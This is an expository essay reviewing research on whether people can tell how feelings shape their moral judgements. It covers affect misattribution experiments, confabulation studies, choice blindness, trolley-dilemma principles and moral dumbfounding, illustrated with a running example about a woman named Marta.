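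He compares this with better evidence for a similar heuristic about risk. Pachur and colleagues asked people to judge various causes of death. The number of cases people could recall among those they knew predicted how common they thought a cause was better than their dread of it did. But dread was at least as good at predicting how risky they thought a cause was, or how much they would spend to prevent one death from it. Unlike those who ran the disgust experiments, these researchers knew beforehand that people didn't have the true figures, and they tested two rules of thumb against each other.

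*Does emotion influence moral judgment or merely motivate morally relevant action?*, from the same lecture course, goes further and says that the small effect of disgust in experiments seems to rule out the affect heuristic. That conclusion is premature, because the heuristic's defenders can reply, as the sentimentalists do, that their claim is about feelings caused by thinking about the act, and disgust at a bad smell isn't one of those. So the near-zero effect of disgust could mean that feelings don't matter much to moral judgement, or that people are good at telling where their feelings come from.

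The same lecture page suggests another way feelings could matter. People watch objects fall and roll all their lives, and from this they gradually form views about how things move, some of them wrong. Briefly changing what someone sees wouldn't alter those views much. Feelings might shape people's moral views in the same gradual way. If so, Marta could know exactly where today's anger came from, set it aside completely, and still judge Tom by a standard that came from years of feeling angry at cheats.

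### Flashed pictures and ratings of paintings

Researchers can test how well people identify the source of a feeling by making that source hard to separate from the thing being judged. In the affect misattribution procedure, participants see a pleasant or unpleasant photograph for a fraction of a second, then something neutral, such as an abstract painting. Their task is to ignore the photograph and say whether the painting is more or less pleasant than average. They tend to call the painting pleasant after a pleasant photograph and unpleasant after an unpleasant one.

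Payne, Cheng and colleagues (2005) introduced the procedure in *An inkblot for attitudes* to measure attitudes that people may not want to admit to, including racial ones. They found that warning people to avoid bias made no difference. The average effect in their experiments was a d of 1.25, roughly eleven times the 0.11 that Landy and Goodwin found for the effect of disgust on moral judgement. The comparison is a little unfair, because participants have almost nothing but their feelings to go on when they rate an abstract painting, whereas a story about bribery gives them plenty of reasons to condemn the bribery.

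A warning failed here, although a casual question about the weather worked. This may be because the warning tells people only that the photographs may influence them in general, not how much of the pleasantness they feel right now came from the photograph. Marta would be in the same position if someone told her that anger makes people harsh.

People are somewhat less likely to mistake the source of a feeling when they are motivated to get the right answer. In *Watch the target! Effects in the affective misattribution procedure become weaker*, Eder and Deutsch (2015) had people judge the meaning of nonsense words, led them to believe that a real word appeared each time, and told them when they had supposedly made a mistake. The items used in place of the photographs still affected people's answers, but less than when people knew they were guessing.

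Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether seeing the source of a feeling weakens its influence. In an experiment with 26 people, *A Double Dissociation between Conscious and Non-conscious Priming of Responses and Affect* reports that the feeling produced by a distracting stimulus spilled over onto neutral symbols only when people couldn't consciously see the distractor. This fits the idea that noticing the source stops the process at the third step. But in *Measuring Implicit Attitudes Toward Digital Health Technologies in Older Adults*, Vinnikova, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found that photographs influenced people more when they stayed on the screen for longer. Compared with an unpleasant photograph, a pleasant one multiplied the odds of a "pleasant" answer by about 11 when shown for 75 milliseconds, and by about 46 when shown for 425. Older people may need more time to take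 in a picture, and they may also have been using the photographs on purpose.

### Whether people notice the influence

If people are using the photographs on purpose, they aren't mistaking the source of a feeling. Yoav Bar-Anan and Brian Nosek raised this possibility in 2012, after finding larger effects among people who later said they had deliberately rated the photographs. Payne and other colleagues replied in *Intention invention and the affect misattribution procedure* (2013) that such reports are incoherent. Effects were also larger among people who said the photographs had influenced them unintentionally, and the same answer can't be both deliberate and unintended. They thought people were inventing an intention to explain what they had done.

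*The Affect Misattribution Procedure Revisited* suggests instead that participants simplify the task to a yes-or-no question, whether the painting is pleasant, and take a pleasant photograph as a yes. In three experiments, slightly changing the answer options weakened the effect, and could cancel or even reverse it. If a feeling simply made the painting look nicer, it is hard to see why the wording of the answers should matter so much.

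Hughes, Cummins and Hussey (2023), in *Effects on the Affect Misattribution Procedure are strongly moderated by influence awareness*, asked people during the task whether the photograph had influenced them, and found a much larger effect when they said it had. If people really do notice the influence, then some of what psychologists had counted as unconscious is conscious. People would then know more about what their feelings do than the procedure's inventors supposed, but would not be very good at preventing it.

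Payne and colleagues found that the effect was just as large when people could skip trials. FORRT's *Intention Invention and the Affect Misattribution Procedure*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Hughes and colleagues instead found a smaller effect when skipping was allowed. That makes sense if people felt a photograph influencing them and skipped those trials.

Another team then ran seven experiments with 2,350 participants and argued that Hughes and colleagues had reversed cause and effect. Suppose someone sees a photograph of a snarling dog, calls the next painting unpleasant, and is asked whether the photograph influenced her. She can see that her answer matches the photograph, so she says yes. In one experiment, people who had to press a key to report an influence did so after 43 per cent of the answers that matched the photograph and 20 per cent of those that didn't.

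Suppose the photographs have no influence, so that half of 200 answers match them by chance. At those rates, people would report an influence 63 times, 43 after matching answers and 20 after the others. Their answers would match the photograph 68 per cent of the time when they reported an influence, and 42 per cent of the time when they didn't. A researcher would find a strong effect wherever people reported one, even though there was no influence for them to notice.

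The photographs in the real experiments did influence people's answers, so this can't be the full explanation. But people showed the same pattern when they judged whether photographs had influenced somebody else, and when the photograph appeared only after they had answered. They can't have been introspecting in either case. A person might still notice the influence on her own answers in some other way, but the reports alone don't show that she does.

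What people report also depends heavily on how researchers ask. When people had to press a key to say that they had *not* been influenced, the share of reported influences rose to 65 per cent after matching answers and 38 per cent after the others. Vinnikova and colleagues asked their first 29 participants to press the "6" key within five seconds if they felt that a photograph had influenced them. Nobody pressed it, although the photographs clearly affected their answers. The next 27 participants saw a simpler screen and only had to press the space bar, and they often reported an influence. As in the earlier research, the photographs' effect was much larger when participants reported an influence. The second group was better educated, so the screen may not be the only reason for the difference, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from the first group's silence that they had noticed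 nothing.

The dispute is still open, and the experiments asked people to rate paintings, not to judge whether an act was wrong. But if people do infer the photographs' influence from the match between the photographs and their own answers, they are doing what Bem described, and the co-worker who overheard Marta's phone call could make the same kind of inference just as well.

### People who are better at identifying their feelings

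The people in those experiments had to say how a feeling had affected them. Other researchers have studied how well people know what they feel, and whether those who know it better are less easily swayed by their feelings.

*Morality in high definition* (Cameron, Payne and Doris, 2013) examines emotion differentiation, the ability to make fine distinctions between one's emotions. This ability could plausibly help at the third step. Someone who just feels bad may attribute the feeling to the shoplifter she is reading about, whereas someone who recognises it as disgust might notice that it fits the smell in the room better. Cameron and colleagues found that unrelated disgust made moral judgements harsher in people who differentiated their emotions poorly. In a second experiment, training people to distinguish emotions more finely reduced the influence of disgust.

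The training result is the more valuable of the two, because people who differ in emotion differentiation probably differ in other ways too. But it concerns knowing which feeling one has. The participants didn't have to report whether disgust had affected their verdicts, and they may have discounted it without realising.

At least one study has also failed to reproduce the finding. In *Relevance of Emotions in Morality* (2013), Heffner and Cameron, advised by Payne, found that people's ability to differentiate emotions made no difference to how disgust related to their later moral judgements. They used few materials, and participants seemed to base later judgements on their earlier ones, which could have hidden an effect. Disgust also has so little influence on average that showing that some people resist it better than others would require a large study.

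Alexithymia is a more serious difficulty in identifying one's own feelings. People with alexithymia would seem especially likely to misattribute stray feelings, since they can hardly trace a feeling to its source if they don't know what it is. *Interoceptive Accuracy Did Not Affect Moral Decision-Making, but Affect Regret Rating* (Tamura, Kobayashi and Ohira, 2022) reviews research on a different question, which found that people with alexithymia are more willing to accept harming someone up close to save more lives, as in the footbridge dilemma. Tamura and colleagues take this to mean that they are less sensitive to the horror of the act. If so, they have less feeling to affect their verdicts. But alexithymia could also involve feeling horror strongly without being able to say what it is. That horror could affect a person's verdict as much as anyone's, and the person would be badly placed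 to report it.

Tamura and colleagues studied interoceptive accuracy, which is how accurately people perceive signals from inside their bodies. They asked 33 female students in Japan to count their heartbeats without taking their pulse, over periods of 25, 35 and 45 seconds, and compared the counts with readings from a sensor on the earlobe. A student who counted 30 beats when her heart beat 40 times would score 0.75 for that period. The students then read six dilemmas about sacrificing a few people to save many, and said what they would do and how much they would regret it.

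The researchers predicted that students who were better at counting their heartbeats would feel the horror of killing more strongly and refuse more often to sacrifice anyone. They found no such relationship. Heartbeat accuracy accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in how often students refused, and sweat responses on the students' hands didn't predict their choices either. Heartbeat accuracy was somewhat related to regret, though. In a dilemma about a bus, more accurate students expected to feel worse about having sacrificed someone, and in one about an orphanage, they expected to feel better about having refused.

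Only 32 students remained in the analysis, so the study would probably have missed a correlation weaker than about 0.35, and a modest effect on moral choice remains possible. The results on regret came from a few of the six dilemmas and could easily be due to chance. Counting heartbeats is also an uncertain test of what people feel in their bodies, because a student who knew her usual heart rate could guess the count well without feeling any beats.

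Even a perfect score would only show that a student could sense her heartbeat accurately. She might feel her heart pounding, correctly conclude that the dilemma frightened her, and still not know whether the fear had determined her answer. Tamura and colleagues asked the students how appropriate their choices were, but not what had led to those choices.

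## How people explain their own moral judgements

When psychologists ask people what led to their choices, they often get a sincere answer that doesn't mention the real cause. In a 1966 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave people a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. Some participants first took a dummy pill after being told it would cause palpitations, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach, symptoms that electric shocks also cause. They put up with four times as much current as participants who had only the shocks to blame for those symptoms, apparently because they attributed their fear to the pill.

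Yet only 3 of the 12 said they had thought anything of the kind. A typical participant suggested that he had built radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to shocks. After hearing the researchers' explanation, participants typically said that many people would probably react that way, but that they themselves hadn't.

The man with the radios was confabulating, which means he sincerely gave an explanation of himself without realising that he had no good evidence for it. A confabulation can still be true, and building radios may really have toughened him up.

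### Nisbett and Wilson's theory

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected many cases like this and proposed that people explain their judgements and actions by looking for a plausible cause, rather than by looking back at the process that led to them. To decide what is plausible, they rely on common assumptions about human nature, patterns they think they have noticed in themselves, or explicit rules, such as that drivers stop because the light is changing. A woman who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the guests may only have asked herself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that nobody she strongly disliked was there.

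These beliefs are often correct, so people often explain themselves correctly. A man who dislikes a stranger for hitting him can easily say why. According to the theory, people get the answer right when the true cause is easy to think of and seems plausible, especially if there is no other plausible cause. Otherwise they tend to get it wrong.

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, perhaps because shoppers like to see everything before they decide. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewer asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Unlike a finer knit, a pair's place on the table isn't a plausible reason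 to prefer it. Nisbett and Wilson admit that some people might have denied the influence to avoid looking silly.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran a more direct test. Women read a file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file said she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant's intelligence, flexibility and sympathy for clients, and how much they liked her. They then estimated how much these details had affected each rating. The researchers calculated the actual effects by comparing the ratings of readers who saw different files. A separate group of observers, who never saw a file, guessed how such details would affect their own ratings.

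For intelligence, the readers' estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual effects, and the observers' estimates had a correlation of 0.98. The readers' estimates for the other ratings were very poor, with correlations of −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility, and the observers did about as badly. Most people know that good grades should make a person seem intelligent, but fewer know that people tend to rate someone more favourably when they expect to meet her.

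Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct self-explanation is not evidence of introspection unless it is more accurate than an onlooker's guess. That seems a fair standard, but the correlations are less reliable than they look, because each one compares only five estimates with five effects. Critics also objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis of the same data found evidence that the readers had some access to what had influenced them. The choice of experiments also matters, because Nisbett and Wilson mostly picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they admit that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

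### When the cause is a feeling

In another of their experiments, the hidden cause was a feeling of dislike. Half the participants watched an interview in which a college teacher with a European accent was warm and enthusiastic, and half watched one in which he was rigid and distrustful of his students. His looks and accent were the same in both. Most people who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Participants denied that their overall liking for him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version claimed the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

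Marta's old resentment over the promotion could work the same way. It would make Tom's conduct look worse to her, and she would then cite that conduct to explain why she thinks so little of him.

The theory also predicts that she will overlook the phone call. If a co-worker asks why she thinks Tom should lose the project, she will think about Tom. What he did is recent and vivid, and it is a good reason to be hard on him, so she has no need to look further. Nisbett and Wilson also think people expect large effects to have large causes, and a squabble about a deposit seems too petty to be the reason a colleague loses his project.

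She is much more likely to mention her anger on the analyst's behalf. People commonly believe that unfairness makes us angry and that anger makes us condemn, so she might well say, "I was furious about what he did to her." She may be right that her anger led to her verdict, but the explanation would sound just as plausible if she had reached the verdict first and become furious afterwards.

Asking Marta directly about the phone call could lead to the opposite mistake. Nisbett and Wilson had students rate a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on the ratings, but 55 per cent of these students said it had lowered at least one of theirs. Once someone points out that a person was angry or distracted, it seems obvious that this affected her. If Marta says, "Yes, I suppose I was still cross about the deposit," that isn't good evidence that the anger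 influenced her judgement.

People don't feel they are guessing when they explain their own moral judgements. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people do have a lot of private knowledge about themselves, and don't notice where it ends. People also seldom get feedback that would prove them wrong. Marta, for example, can't find out how she would have judged if her landlord had paid up.

### Defending the opposite opinion

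The stockings study shows that position influenced the group's choices, but any one woman who chose the right-hand pair could have had her own reason. Researchers can avoid this problem by secretly swapping a person's recorded answer and asking her to explain the one she never gave. Failing to notice the swap is called choice blindness, and people who miss it often defend the new answer.

*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment of this kind. People chose which of two women's faces they found more attractive, and the experimenter then used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. They missed 87 per cent of the swaps at the time, and some justified their choice by pointing to features that only the rejected woman had.

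Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with twelve statements. About half saw general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The rest saw issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether it was right to shelter immigrants whom the government had ordered to leave.

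The first page of the questionnaire, which was on a clipboard, had a lightly glued slip of paper with some of the statements printed on it and reversed versions hidden underneath. When a participant folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off. When she turned back to the page, her ratings of those statements were next to statements that meant the opposite. If she had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale, her rating now indicated strong agreement that it should be permitted. She then read three of her answers aloud, two of them reversed, and explained them. To make sure she had understood each answer, the experimenter summed it up in a question beginning "so you do agree that" or "so you don't agree that".

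Participants corrected the reversed answer, or said afterwards that something had seemed wrong, for 44 per cent of the principles and 50 per cent of the news issues. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one of the two swaps. Those who objected usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. People with more extreme ratings noticed more often, but people still missed 31 per cent of the swaps when their answers were at the very ends of the scale. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than the rest.

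Three raters then read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. All three agreed that 53 per cent of the participants had argued for the reverse of their own view at least once. The more extreme the swapped answer, the more strongly people tended to argue for it.

Someone who explains why she favours surveillance, minutes after saying that she opposes it, can't be describing what led her to her original answer. That doesn't mean people also make up explanations for answers they did give. She may have trusted the mark on the form over her memory, since her own mark is normally excellent evidence of what she thinks. She may also have taken the request to explain her rating as a request to defend it, as Dancák thinks people usually do when they explain moral judgements. But if people could easily recall what had moved them a few minutes earlier, they should have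 noticed the swapped answers more often than they did.

Choice blindness also poses a problem for theories that base moral judgement on feeling. Hall and colleagues say their results fit Haidt's claim that people construct their reasons after making a judgement. But they also point out that if people had strong gut feelings about these questions, the reversed statements should have felt wrong.

*Is the Emotional Dog Blind to Its Choices?* reports an attempt to reconcile the two findings. The idea was that people who see the false answer while still reading might adjust their intuition to fit it. The researchers had participants judge whether various acts were wrong, then showed them some of the descriptions again with the opposite of their original answer. Half saw this answer during the second reading and half saw it only afterwards, when they had presumably already formed an intuition about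 the act. The researchers expected the latter group to reject the false answers more often, but found no difference. This counts against their explanation, but not against moral intuitions in general, which may have been equally strong or equally weak in both groups. Another possible explanation is that survey statements about privacy and welfare don't arouse much feeling in most people.

Alternatively, the swapped answers may feel slightly wrong to people, but not wrong enough for them to object. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, reversed 4,848 answers in an online survey before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Participants accepted 55 per cent of the reversals, but were less confident in these answers than in their real ones, which the researchers call "unconscious detection of self-deception". However,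 the program always moved a reversed answer to a point just past the middle of the scale, and people may be less confident in any answer near the middle.

Rieznik and colleagues also ran a face-to-face version with 56 people. At the end, the experimenters told participants that their (partly reversed) answers put them closer to the candidate they opposed. Nobody changed their mind about how to vote, and one of the main reasons they gave was a strong feeling against voting for the other party. So people do sometimes name a feeling as the cause of a choice, at least when the feeling is one that voters commonly have and aren't ashamed of.

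### Principles that people follow but can't state

To find out whether an explanation matches what produced a judgement, researchers need some independent evidence of what produced it. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, got this evidence by changing one feature of a story at a time. They tested three principles:

- Action: causing harm is worse than allowing it.
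- Intention: harming someone as a means to a goal is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect.
- Contact: harming someone by touching them is worse than doing it without touching them.

In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge, so that his body slows a runaway boxcar and saves five people. In another, Frank does the same by pushing the man, which adds physical contact. In a third, Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track but also drops a man in front of it. Dennis doesn't need the man to be there, so the death is a side effect. Across 18 pairs of stories, the average judgements of 332 people matched what the principles predict, although the difference in one pair could have been due to chance.

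The researchers then showed people pairs of stories that they had judged differently and asked them to explain why. An explanation counted as sufficient if it mentioned any real difference that could account for the judgements. The table gives the results for 526 explanations, some of which fall into more than one row.

| What people said | Action | Contact | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a sufficient explanation | 81% | 60% | 32% |
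| Gave a principle that didn't fit their judgements | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Were unsure how to explain, or said they couldn't | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Denied any moral difference between the cases | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| Blamed a slip, or relied on facts not in the story | 10% | 32% | 29% |

Coders often disagreed about which explanations belonged in the second row, so those figures are rough.

Most people could state the action principle, though they may have spotted it only when they saw the two stories side by side, rather than having it in mind while judging. Fewer than a third could explain why they judged intended harm more harshly. Some said they must have clicked the wrong button, or had assumed that nobody would die when the story said somebody would. People gave such excuses after 5 per cent of the action pairs they judged and 9 per cent of the others. Genuine slips should have been about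 equally common whichever principle a pair tested, so Cushman and colleagues think that at least some of the excuses were confabulations.

*A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) reports a similar result from about 5,000 visitors to a website. In its versions of the switch and footbridge dilemmas, 89 per cent of people thought it permissible to divert the train, and 11 per cent thought it permissible to shove the man. These cases differ in several ways, so the researchers wrote another pair in which both agents throw a switch. In that pair, 56 per cent approved when the one man's death was the means of saving the five, and 72 per cent approved when it was a side effect. Most people couldn't give a justification that accounted for their judgements. Whether a death is a means or a side effect matters less than the footbridge case alone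 would suggest, but it seems to affect judgements that people can't explain.

### A hidden principle need not be a feeling

If people can't say why intended harm seems worse to them, that suggests their judgement was intuitive. Whether a feeling drove it is a separate question, as Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) recognise in *Our multi-system moral psychology*.

Hauser and colleagues suggest that people unconsciously work out what an agent caused and intended, and that this analysis contributes to their moral judgement. Emotion might also contribute, either before or after. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the differences between acting and not acting, and between means and side effects, also affect people's non-moral thinking about events. Their evidence suggests that these non-moral effects explain the effects on moral judgement. In that case, someone who judges Evan more harshly than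 Dennis may be relying on an unemotional analysis that she can't put into words.

A principle that people can state might still depend on a feeling. Many participants correctly said that they had objected to physical contact, but Cushman and colleagues note that they were relatively unwilling to defend this as a good moral reason. Perhaps pushing seems worse because the thought of it is horrifying. The evidence from patients with brain damage gives this some support. If so, someone who explains, "It's because he pushed him," would be right about which fact made the difference without knowing that it affected her verdict through a feeling.

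These experiments can't show how often people overlook an emotional cause, because they test whether people can name a feature of the story and didn't measure what participants felt. The closest case is the hypnosis experiment, in which the researchers induced the disgust themselves. Cushman and colleagues cite it as parallel evidence because participants who couldn't give a principled reason for their condemnation confabulated one.

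### Evidence that reasons affect judgements

Thinking about reasons changed people's moral judgements in three experiments that Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski published in 2023. This shouldn't happen if people's reasons come only after their judgements. People who thought about the reasons for their choices in moral dilemmas were more sensitive to moral norms than people who answered intuitively or thought about their intuitions, meaning that their answers depended more on whether a norm required or prohibited the act. Thinking about reasons had no consistent effect on how much people cared about the consequences.

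This fits poorly with Greene's theory, which predicts that reasoning makes people care more about consequences. It also counts against the idea that moral reasoning is only a commentary on verdicts people have already reached. But the participants thought about reasons because researchers told them to. The experiments don't show that the reasons people give in ordinary life, without being asked to reflect first, are the ones that led to their judgements.

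The rules people say they accept can also predict their judgements. *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* reports studies in which people judged policies that either harmed a resource to prevent greater harm or let the greater harm happen. When people considered one policy at a time, how much they approved of doing harm depended partly on which moral rules they endorsed and partly on whether they tended to think intuitively or deliberately. When they saw both policies together, their approval depended on the total harm, not on whether someone caused or allowed it. A person who says "I don't think one should do harm, even for a good end" might therefore be equally sincere in both cases, but explain her judgement correctly when she sees one policy and incorrectly when she sees both. The link between rules and judgements of single policies is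 only a correlation, and people might endorse a rule because it fits the judgements they already make.

Reasoning can interrupt an automatic judgement before it is complete. Fine (2006) argues in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?* that an automatic judgement may also be the product of earlier reasoning that has become a habit. Suppose Marta spent a month at university arguing about plagiarism and decided that taking credit for other people's work is a kind of theft. Twenty years later she condemns Tom instantly. If she says it's because he stole the analyst's work, she is giving the right reason, although she did no reasoning that afternoon. An experimenter who only measured how quickly she answered would probably conclude that she had made up the reason afterwards.

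### Interpretation and direct access

The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further than Nisbett and Wilson. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) he argues that people learn even what they judge, decide and intend by interpreting themselves, using the same ability with which they read other people's minds. They have more evidence about themselves, because they also have their inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings. On this view, Marta finds out that she thinks Tom was dishonest by interpreting the words "what a cheat" in her head and the heat in her face, rather than by observing her judgement directly. She does this so quickly that she isn't aware of interpreting anything.

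Choice blindness fits this theory well. A form with someone's own marks on it is just the kind of evidence an interpreter would use, and people who trusted the form apparently got their own opinions wrong. They shouldn't have needed the form if they could look inward and find their opinion of email surveillance.

Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich think people have a mechanism that gives them direct access to their current beliefs and desires, and that working out the causes of their thoughts is a separate task that requires theorising. The stockings experiment is consistent with this view, because participants knew which pair they preferred and were wrong only about why. A defender of the view can explain choice blindness by saying that people usually have direct access to their opinions but rely on interpretation when shown misleading evidence.

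Carruthers objects that people with two ways of knowing their own minds ought sometimes to notice which one they are using. As far as anyone can tell, a confabulated answer feels the same as an accurate one, so a person's confidence is no guide to whether she has direct access. This doesn't show that people lack direct access, just as confusing something remembered with something imagined doesn't show that they lack memory. The swaps that participants did notice don't settle the matter either, because the participants may have looked inward and found that they disagreed with the statement, or may just have remembered what they had marked a few minutes earlier.

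The two views differ less about feelings than one might expect. Carruthers allows that people are directly aware of bodily feelings, so both he and his opponents can say that Marta knows she is worked up. But neither side claims that she is directly aware of how much of her opinion of Tom is due to the landlord.

The best time to ask Marta about her judgement of Tom might be while she is still making it. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that their studies couldn't rule out accurate reports from people who had practised introspection, or who were interrupted mid-judgement and told to watch their own thinking. If the co-worker had stopped Marta halfway through her first sentence about Tom, she might have mentioned the deposit.

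## Moral judgements kept without reasons

Most people in the experiments described so far gave some explanation for their judgements, even if it was wrong. Sometimes people admit that they can't give a reason for a moral judgement but keep it anyway, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding. A dumbfounded person who says "I can't explain it, it just feels wrong" appears to be naming a feeling as the source of her judgement. If she is right, she knows where her judgement comes from, while people with better explanations may not know where theirs come from.

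### Julie and Mark

The best-known evidence comes from *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), which describes interviews with about 30 students at the University of Virginia. The study never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Psychologists usually cite an unpublished manuscript, although Lund University's psychology department issued a version as a report.

In one story, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, decide to have sex while on holiday together. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. In another, a woman who works in a pathology lab cooks and eats flesh from a body donated for research. The researchers wrote both stories so that nobody gets hurt, because harm is the reason Western participants would normally give for condemning something.

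*Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture slides that quotes the manuscript at length, describes three other tasks. The students considered whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, a dilemma people can readily argue either way. The experimenter also dipped a sterilised cockroach in juice and asked them to drink it, and offered them two dollars to sign a paper selling him their soul. A note on the paper said it wasn't legally binding.

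In each task, the interviewer asked what the student thought (or would do) and why, then argued against the answer. Haidt told Tamler Sommers how this usually went (*Jonathan Haidt*, 2005). A student would say that incest leads to genetic abnormalities, and the interviewer would point out the birth control. Nobody replied that it was fine, then. Students looked for another reason, such as damage to the relationship, and the interviewer rebutted that too. When they ran out of reasons, some students laughed in an embarrassed, puzzled way. Others were what Murphy called "comfortably dumbfounded", and calmly said that they couldn't explain it but it was wrong.

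The researchers looked for two main signs of dumbfounding: unsupported declarations, such as "It's just wrong to do that!", and statements that the student couldn't explain her view. Both were rarest in the Heinz dilemma. Compared with Heinz, students made significantly more unsupported declarations about the incest story, and they said more often that they couldn't explain their views on incest, cannibalism or the sale of their soul. The interviewer also argued with students about Heinz, so being argued with can't fully explain the dumbfounding.

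Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) report in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that 20 per cent of the students initially said that what the siblings did was OK, and 32 per cent said so by the end. The other 68 per cent were not necessarily dumbfounded, since some may have kept their verdict because they still had a reason for it. McHugh (2018) notes in *It's wrong but I can't explain why!* that the manuscript doesn't give the number of students its authors classed as dumbfounded.

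### From "no reason" to "a feeling"

Haidt took the interviews to show that people can know that something is wrong without needing the reasons they give for it. When they hear about Julie and Mark, he thinks, they feel a flash of revulsion, and that tells them it was wrong. This fits his social intuitionist model, in which reasoning mostly comes after the judgement. But the interviews support the claim about revulsion only by ruling out reasons, and that argument needs at least these premises:

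- The student has no reason left, rather than one that she can't put into words or has stopped mentioning.
- If a reason had produced her judgement, she would give up the judgement when she lost the reason.
- If no reason produced her judgement, a feeling did.

The first premise is doubtful because, as the experiments on trolley dilemmas found, people can follow a principle that they are unable to state.

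Keeping a moral judgement without reasons is doubtful evidence that feeling drives it, because beliefs of all kinds outlive the evidence for them. In 1980, Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross gave some people invented cases suggesting that risk-takers make better firefighters, and gave others cases suggesting that they make worse ones. They then told people that the cases were worthless as evidence, but people's beliefs changed very little, presumably for reasons other than strong gut feelings about firefighters.

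The third premise leaves out unemotional intuitions and rules that people learned long ago and now apply without thinking. The interviews had no independent measure of feeling that could rule these out. The students rated how far their judgements came from reasoning or from a "gut feeling", but those ratings are also self-explanations, and the question is whether people can explain their own judgements accurately.

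People can also run out of reasons when disgust isn't involved. Sommers asked Haidt for examples of moral truths, and Haidt suggested that people should take care of those they have authority over. When Sommers asked what made that true, Haidt struggled to answer and remarked that he now felt like a subject in one of his own dumbfounding experiments. All justifications stop somewhere, so someone who can't defend her most basic principle may still have reasoned from it to her verdict.

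### Whether people believed the story

Royzman and colleagues suspected that many people condemn Julie and Mark because they don't believe the happy ending. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average). They were much less willing to believe that the relationship wouldn't suffer (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20).

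That alone doesn't rule out dumbfounding, because an interviewer might talk people out of their doubts. So the researchers interviewed another 28 students, 21 of whom condemned the siblings. These students picked their reasons from a printed list and could add their own. The interviewer then told nearly all of them that the siblings had taken every precaution and had no regrets, and that it was "a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". None changed their verdict. When they went through the list again, they gave an average of 0.28 reasons, down from about two.

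At the end, the interviewer asked whether they were able to believe that the siblings' behaviour would have no bad consequences. All 21 said no. How common dumbfounding was in these interviews therefore depends on what one counts:

| Possible sign of dumbfounding | Students, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Kept condemning the siblings | 21 |
| Withdrew at least one reason | 17 |
| Said they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong | 15 |
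| Had no reason left, by the researchers' count | 0 |

Some students withdrew reasons that the interviewer hadn't challenged. Ten had said that incest breaks a moral rule, an objection that doesn't depend on harm. Seven of them later said they had no strong reason, after hearing only that nobody was harmed. Some students also withdrew their worries about harm while still expecting harm. When the researchers pointed this out, all the students they asked agreed that they shouldn't have. Most said they had felt under pressure or thought they were supposed to assume there was no harm. About a third couldn't explain why they had done it.

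So people who say "I have no reason" can be mistaken about why they made their judgement, or just polite to an insistent interviewer. However, the students chose from a list that the researchers wrote, while Haidt's students had no list. People can recognise a good reason when they read it, even if they had never thought of it before.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues tried to find people who really had no reasons for their judgement. They asked 53 students to judge the siblings, Julie and Mark, and 68 per cent condemned them. Four weeks later they asked the same students whether they believed that nobody was harmed, and whether breaking a moral rule for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Fourteen students answered yes to both, which left them with no obvious grounds for condemning the siblings, but four of them had done so.

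The researchers interviewed these four and pointed out the inconsistency. One woman changed her verdict, and another decided that harmless acts can be wrong after all. One man explained that he had meant only that society disapproves. The last man admitted that his answers conflicted, but wouldn't or couldn't change any of them. Royzman and colleagues counted him as the only dumbfounded person among the 53, a rate of 1.9 per cent.

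That figure may understate how common dumbfounding is. It includes the students who approved of the siblings' behaviour and so had no condemnation to defend. More seriously, the researchers excluded anyone who had a reason available, whether or not it had contributed to their judgement. Someone might condemn the siblings out of revulsion, then conclude that anything so wrong was bound to end badly. Royzman and colleagues accept that this may happen, but reply that a person who believes in the harm still has a reason. That is a fair objection to calling the person dumbfounded, but their judgement may still depend on their revulsion.

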